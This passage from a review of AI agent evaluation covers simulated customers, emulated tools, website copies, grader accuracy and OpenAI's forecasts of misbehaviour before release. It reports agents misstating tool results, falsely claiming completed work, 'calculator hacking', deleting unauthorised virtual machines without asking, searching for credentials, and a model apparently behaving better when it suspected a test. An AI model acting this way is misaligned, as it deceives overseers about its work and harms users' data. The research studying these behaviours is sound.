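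The team then had people play the customer. It ran each shop task five times in simulation and picked 18, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants each tried four tasks in a chat window, following written instructions. There were nine groups, most with about 40 people. Six were American, divided by age and by whether they spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

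The way the team picked the 18 tasks gave the agent an average success rate of 50% in simulation. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. These averages were close because the simulator made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy, and the errors largely cancelled out. On tasks it had never completed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Across the six levels of difficulty, the success rates in simulation and with people differed by an average of 15.1 points.

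Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the team picked them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some "impossible" tasks might have succeeded on a sixth run with the same simulator. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but it comes from only three tasks.

The simulator was also a better substitute for some people than for others:

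| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap between simulation and people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects remained after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

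Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. In the simulated failures, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. In the human ones, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out clear requests and might neglect how it handles confused ones. Some of the human mistakes may come from the experiment itself, since a paid participant can skip a line of the instructions, which is not quite the same as a customer forgetting an order number.

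*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States, using a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time.

Differences in how people and GPT-4o wrote may explain this. When the agent asked one participant for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember its order number, and finished the task in three turns rather than the participant's eight. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, a participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas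 GPT-4o apologised and suggested that the agent do something else in the meantime.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did worse than most. One of them sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. One such prompt reduced the share of polite messages from GPT-5-mini from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

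For a developer who needs only a success rate, the best simulators were fairly accurate. When GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini played the customer, the success rate differed from the rate with human participants by an average of about 10 points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8 points between different groups of participants.

### Language models in the role of tools

The shop's simulated refund tool is a small program, and someone has to write one for every tool in a test. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, avoided this work with ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to simulate the tools. GPT-4 receives a tool's description, the agent's call and everything that has happened so far, and writes a plausible result. In the kettle example, it would read that the refund tool takes an order number and an amount, then write "accepted"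 or an error message.

This method lets developers test an agent with tools that do not exist yet or are too dangerous to use in a test, such as bank transfers. But the model has no database behind it, so it may return an order that it earlier reported as missing. Its only information about the payment company comes from the description and its own training.

Such a test shows what the agent does if a tool responds in a certain way, but not how often the real tool responds that way. It is therefore better suited to finding dangerous behaviour than to establishing that an agent is safe to release. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be genuine failures with real tools, so about three in ten were false positives. That figure does not account for failures ToolEmu missed. OpenAI has since used simulated tools to test coding agents.

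A language model can also simulate whole web pages. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes agents that trained on such pages, mostly by filling in and submitting forms, and then did similar tasks in an actual browser. Their success in the browser rose by 20 to 27 points on three kinds of task after training. A strict check of the browser runs required the agent to submit the right values and leave protected fields alone. The language model that also graded these runs accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the attempts that failed the strict check and rejected none that passed it, but both methods ranked four versions of the agent in the same order. The pages in the browser came from the simulated tasks, so these results do not show how the agents would do on live websites.

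### Services that go wrong

Simulated tools usually work. For *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 199 short tool-calling tasks and added 22 kinds of fault, one at a time. They based each kind on a problem reported by users of real agent software or documented in earlier research, and sorted the faults into the same four categories as Liu and colleagues. They tested 21 models, almost all open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

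| Category | Example of a fault | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | The first call returns a timeout or another error | About 30 points |
| Reward | The wrong tool has a name that suggests it is fast or cheap, although its description shows otherwise | About 40 points |

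Liu and colleagues expected transitions to cause the most trouble, but here misleading names and descriptions caused more. Larger models were not reliably more robust. After a tool error, accuracy fell by 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 38 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The test puts an error into the first call of every task, so the drops in score do not predict how the agent will perform after release. If a real service fails on 1% of first calls, a 30-point drop on those tasks lowers the agent's overall score by 0.3 points. The scoring also treats retrying after an error as correct, so the refund agent would earn full marks here for its double payment. The study shows which faults a test without injected errors can miss, but nobody has run these tasks on live services to see how often those faults occur.

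Adding faults during training helped a small model handle tool errors, even though its training included none. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Tool errors lowered its accuracy by 23 points, compared with 32 points for a model given the same training without faults. The model trained with faults also gave up less often when a call failed.

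### Copies of websites

Testing agents on live websites is difficult. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one well-known live test, and that changes to the sites had made 22% of another test's tasks out of date. Over five months, the project's 57 contributors used coding agents to build working copies of 153 sites. They then compared four agents' scores on live sites and on copies of the same sites.

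| Agent | Score on live sites | Score on copies |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 |

All four models scored higher on the copies than on the live sites and ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.1 trailed the large Qwen model by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the copies.

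*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of outdated content and blocked access. If so, the copies may be a fairer test of an agent's skill, but they don't show whether it can get past bot detection to complete a customer's booking. Blocking is probably not the whole explanation. The small Qwen model scored ten points higher on the copies, even though its live score matches one that the project reports elsewhere with attempts stopped by CAPTCHAs left out.

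Copying also introduces errors. In a pilot study of 26 copies, human reviewers found 14 with broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process and compared some of its copies with WebHarbor's. Its copies looked more like the original in 12 of 14 blind comparisons and tied in the other two, but they passed only 63.3% of functional tests, against 76.7% for WebHarbor's. How closely a copy resembled the original was a poor guide to how well it worked, as was also true of simulated robot video.

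Two other papers tested agents on both simulated and real websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) gave three models tedious chores on copies of websites, such as averaging prices over many pages, and 70 other chores on real sites. GPT-5 scored 48.3% on the copies and 31.4% on the real sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The models ranked in the same order on both, but since the chores differed, the change in scores may not be due to the use of copies. In *WebShop* (2022), agents trained in a simulated shop did about as well on Amazon and eBay. They did better on Amazon than on eBay, where the range of products was less like the simulated one.

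A test can also use the live site and replace almost nothing. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, reservations and job applications. The agent works on the real site until it sends the message that would place the order, which software blocks and records. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Some agents ran into bot detection, some refused harmless requests, and some stopped just before the last step. The same models score far higher on copied websites, but the tasks there are different, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of copying.

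The set-up in *ClawBench* resembles the hardware-in-the-loop benches for car controllers, except that the site never responds to the agent's final message. The test therefore could not detect the lost confirmation that led the refund agent to pay twice.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of a whole business, first in simulation and then in reality. In its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee for its vending machine. A formula calculates sales from prices, the season, the weather and other factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended with slightly less than $500.

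In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the shop lost money. Unlike the simulated customers, who could only buy or not buy, the real ones sent the agent messages. They talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold below cost.

In a second phase later that year, the project expanded to New York and London. The agent had newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and other agents to work with. Weeks with a loss became rare, but staff could still talk it into bad deals. The simulated and real shops used different models and sold different goods, so the results can't be used to calculate the simulator's error rate. They do show that it lacked customers who haggle. Andon Labs' next version, *Vending-Bench 2*, includes suppliers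 who try to overcharge the agent and customers who demand refunds.

### Automatic graders

A test can have realistic users and services and still pass bad work. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, the agent gets a problem that someone reported in a real open-source project. An automated grader then runs tests on the agent's changes to the code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this grader with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 patches by people that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches came from an AI.

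The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points below the automated ones on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some rejected patches worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, which makes them false clearances even if style doesn't matter. The opposite error was rare. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly failed patch for only one problem.

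The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that a 60% score on this test does not mean an agent's patches would be good enough for 60% of such problems.

Automated tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that programmers often write a project's tests to check one particular change. Such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

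In customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared τ-bench's database check with the participants' own opinions. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a customer will be pleased with a refund that breaks the shop's rules and can't see whether the agent changed the wrong entry in the database. A developer has to decide whose requirement a test is meant to check before calling either verdict wrong.

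Many tests use a language model as the grader because no simple program can judge the result. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o's verdicts on web agents matched people's only 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grader in *ClawBench*, seems much better. It passed GPT-5.4 on 6.5% of the tasks, while a human reviewer passed GPT-5.4 on 8.5%, and the two graders agreed on 85% of the verdicts.

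Those percentages are misleading because the model and the human agreed only on failures. Of the 153 tasks, the model passed 10, the human passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 + 13 = 23, they had no passes in common, and their similar totals were a coincidence. The overlap was much greater when the same grader judged Sonnet 4.6's own runs. The model passed 51, the human passed 53, and the figures imply that they agreed on 47 of those passes.

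### Whether the best agent still comes first

A developer choosing between agents may not need accurate scores if the test ranks the agents correctly. WebHarbor's four agents ranked in the same order on copied and live websites, as did WebChoreArena's three models. These samples are small. Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and four agents one time in 24.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses agents' results on a selection of tasks from eight benchmarks to predict how they will do on each whole benchmark. In some cases the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent, but the predicted ranking was still good. The best method of selecting tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even in the least favourable set-up. Because the selected tasks came from the same benchmarks as the rest, this is evidence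 that a shorter test can preserve the ranking, but not that the ranking holds in deployment.

When the tasks change more, rankings can become unreliable. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that developers should judge rankings by their predictive validity, meaning how well an agent's rank on one set of tests predicts its rank on tests outside that set. They cite a competition in which agents from 149 teams handled industrial equipment maintenance and received a public score and a score on hidden tests. For planning, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams, and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tests. For carrying out the work, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, so the public ranking did not help predict the hidden one, though with so few teams the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

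Patel and colleagues propose three checks of increasing difficulty. The easiest is to hold back some tasks at random. A harder one is to rank agents on one type of equipment, such as chillers, and see whether the ranking holds for another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest is to reword the requests, rename the machines and add irrelevant details. They also state in advance which results would refute their position, such as rankings that correlate at 0.85 or more in at least two of the three checks. They have not yet run this study, and even the hardest check uses tests rather than real work.

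Nobody has shown whether tests with simulated customers rank agents in the same order as tests with real people. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent with people, as did Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who tested a second agent only with simulators. The rankings could differ, because a simulated customer that volunteers every detail may make an agent that can handle vague requests look no better than one that cannot.

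In a similar case from METR's results, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of test-passing patches for the maintainers to review (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. A team choosing by the automated score would have rated the three agents nearly equal.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people. If the agents' ranking changes, the developer finds out before release, at a fraction of the cost of testing everything with people.

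## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

When researchers replace a simulated customer with a real person, that person is usually still acting out an invented task. OpenAI has tried a method that starts from real use. It resamples conversations with a released model to forecast how often a new one will misbehave. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation, and their July 2026 paper compares its forecasts with what happened in real use after three releases.

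### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the released model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions of an automatic grader for each kind of misbehaviour, then count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
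5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If a grader flags 40 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. A real rate of 30 per 100,000 would mean the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues always divide the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast of 45 would be equally wrong. They also add half a case to each count, as Zhan and colleagues did for the smart-home devices, because a count of zero would otherwise make the error infinite.

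The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model has not. The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each of the last three models, it forecast behaviour from conversations with the previous model. The data, and therefore the forecasts, exclude business customers, software that calls the models directly, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

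The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not show how the user would respond or what the model would do ten messages later. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The same graders produce the forecast and the real rate, so a close match between the two doesn't show that the graders are right. A grader that misses half the harassment will miss about half of it both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. For deception, the graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the graders may miss deception both before and after release.

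OpenAI researchers published an earlier version of the method in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, summarises that work's main finding, that the researchers could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common despite imperfect simulation. The company then used the method as a pilot check before releasing GPT-5.4, and would have investigated further if the forecasts had shown a substantial deterioration.

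### Whether a problem will grow or shrink

OpenAI already had a test for harmful content made of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. If a new model fails more of these prompts than the old one, that suggests the problem will grow after release. The test covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
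|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation was clearly better for large changes. Its one large miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The difficult prompts also gave the wrong result there. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

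For small changes, neither method was much better than chance. Errors here matter less, because a developer can usually tolerate a small change. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer who sees a predicted rise cannot count on the prediction being right 12 times out of 13.

Three of the difficult prompts' six large misses were ties on extremism. All the models had passed every prompt on that topic, so the test predicted no change each time. These ties show a weakness of a test that has become too easy, but they explain much of the gap between the difficult prompts and the simulation. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

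Only four of the 13 large changes came with the release of GPT-5.4. The team made the forecasts for the two earlier models when the real rates already existed.

### Forecast rates, and the guess that nothing changes

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three models, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratio. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

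The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4, statements the model believes to be false are about 70 times as common as content that supports extremism. Anyone who knows the old model's rates can predict such differences without a simulation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

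The following table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
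| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for tool results was very useful. Misstatements about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed the increase.

The forecast failed worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour by a factor of 21. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the problem nearly to disappear, but it tripled. At the real rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, so chance in sampling alone does not explain the low forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

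Overall, the simulation did not beat the guess that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The team scored each forecast by how unlikely it had made the real count, so lower scores were better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. Some of that difference comes from how the behaviours were grouped, since a guess of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot.

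The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation gained most on tool results and lost most on false statements. It would have won overall if the false-statements category were excluded. That category may be unreliable, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may make the grader flag innocent replies. But the team chose its categories in advance so that nobody could drop an inconvenient one later.

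The method also searches for misbehaviour that no one has thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the team later simulated that release, its automatic search found the behaviour. The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new misbehaviour of comparable frequency. Rediscovering one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the search would find a new one.

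### Forecasts revised after release

Researchers often register their predictions publicly before seeing the results, so that they can't change the predictions or the scoring afterwards without others noticing. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, but some things did not go as planned.

They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release, but the system card and the dates of the measurement period suggest that the release was on 5 March. The discrepancy makes little difference because the real conversations used to check the forecasts began on 12 March.

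The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after release. The categories, measurement period and scoring rules stayed the same. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates used for the check, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcomes. OpenAI's summary in June called the forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision.

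The team looked at the real rates from 21 April and then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A bug had made the forecasts from difficult prompts less accurate than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast that assumed no change look much worse than it was.

| Version of the analysis | Average score against the guess of no change | Average score against difficult prompts |
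|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts of 20 April | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were better. The team took the differences in score for the nine behaviours that the difficult prompts cover and reversed their signs in every possible combination, 512 in all. In 24 of these, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

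That is just below 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance, but Williams and colleagues do not say it confirms their hypothesis, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The corrections were necessary and counted against their own method, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. Still, the result is fragile because the p-value moved from 0.13 to 0.006 to 0.047 as the forecasts and data changed. The result also comes from a single release.

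The revision didn't improve every forecast. The March system card had estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The later forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the real rate was 63.4. If both forecasts used the same grader, the earlier one was closer.

### Separating simulator error from changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently than they used the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 twice, once on conversations people had held with GPT-5.2 and once on conversations they had held with GPT-5.4, which were available only after its release.

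Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 30 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 produces it at a rate of 12 in the simulation based on its own conversations, and 15 in the simulation based on GPT-5.2's. The conversations behind the rates of 30 and 12 come from the same release, so the 2.5-fold error between them must come from the simulated environment. The rates of 12 and 15 come from the same model and environment, so the 1.25-fold difference between them comes from the conversations. The two errors go in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is wrong by a factor of 2 rather than 2.5.

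In the real study, differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. It has since fixed this. Tools whose answers change over time, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

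A likely reason for the pattern is that traffic changes gradually, since most people ask GPT-5.4 the same kinds of things they asked GPT-5.2. But a fault in the simulated browser can affect every reply that uses the browser, and so nearly eliminate a behaviour such as calculator hacking. The results would differ after a release that gave people new things to do with the model, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work in that case.

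Traffic also changes between releases. The team found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. The team had sampled conversations from a model's whole period of use, and now thinks that using the most recent ones might have improved the forecasts.

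OpenAI has kept using the method and changing it. The GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, described the simulation as "still experimental" and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median environment error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. OpenAI measured this by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so the figures exclude any error caused by changes in traffic.

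For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared one simulation with another rather than with real rates. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out in such a comparison, which is also why a flawed robot simulator can still rank policies correctly. OpenAI predicted that sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. It tested many behaviours without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the predicted changes may be due to chance.

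OpenAI did not score its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. In April, it forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found no significant difference between the two models when it simulated both with the new version, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement. Users of the gem5 hardware simulator had the same problem when a new version changed their predicted running times. To check a forecast fairly, a developer has to keep the old version of the simulation and its graders running until it has data from real use.

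### Simulated tools for coding agents

The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered chat, where a reply usually needs few tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services. The recording contains no results for commands that only the new model runs. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the missing results, as in ToolEmu. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 repeated the last part, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. This simulator had four aids that ToolEmu's lacked:

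- **The original recording.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result. The recording also preserves temporary faults, such as a service that didn't respond.
- **A copy of the code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on this copy in an isolated environment and return the real output.
- **A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.** This shows what each tool's answers normally look like.
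- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up current information but cannot change anything.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more. The team had also improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result doesn't depend on an untuned judge.

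Later judges did somewhat better. For the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol compared real runs with simulated runs of its own, and chose the simulated one 42% of the time. The models and tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that the first judge was too weak, but it suggests that the 49.5% result depended as much on the judge as on the simulator.

Even a result close to 50% from a perfect judge would be little evidence that a simulator reproduces rare events. Suppose 5% of real runs contain a timeout, and the simulator never produces one but is otherwise perfect. The judge recognises the real run whenever it contains a timeout and guesses in the other 95% of cases, so it chooses the simulated run 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a perfect simulator. But if the agent misbehaves only after timeouts, the forecast rate of misbehaviour will be zero. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected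 tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, which is one reason they gave the simulator the original recording.

Comparing how often the agent misbehaves is a better check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at similar rates to those in the original work. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but it is an easy case, because a model repeating its own work will often make the same tool calls as in the recording. The recording is less useful to the simulator when a new model takes a different approach.

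Before the broader release of its new coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a simulation to predict that it would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. OpenAI reports that monitoring showed an increase of similar size when its own staff used the agent. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

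This is better evidence than any judgement of realism, because it concerns the behaviour the simulation was meant to predict. However, it was not a pure forecast, because some of the tasks came from employees' use of a slightly earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation already included some of the ways people would use the new model.

OpenAI forecast that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model and flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test much more often than the reasoning in the original work did, so it may have behaved better in the simulation than it would on real tasks. Despite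 the general improvement, Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Severe actions occurred in about one in 1,600 of Astra's runs and one in 740 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. They are so rare that a simulator could get every severe case wrong with almost no effect on how often a judge mistakes its runs for real ones. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about its internal use, because outside customers give the agent different work.

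### Forecasts from public conversations

Few outside researchers can see a company's user conversations, so most cannot run this method on production traffic. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users chatted with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their anonymised chats published.

The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That improvement is modest, but surprising because the conversations were two or three years old and often very short.

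In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a larger version with five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. An outside researcher could therefore tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not whether a problem affects 2 or 10 users in 100,000.

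The average combines errors of very different sizes. For six types of misbehaviour closely connected with agents' work, such as misstating tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is probably because WildChat contains little work with tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Even so, WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

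Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for deception and similar behaviour in Sheahan and Carroll's study rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain. A grader given only a confident answer has little basis for judging whether the model had doubts.

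Both studies come from OpenAI and check forecasts only for its own models. WildChat may suit those models unusually well, because its conversations were with earlier versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to compare forecasts from public data with their own private records.

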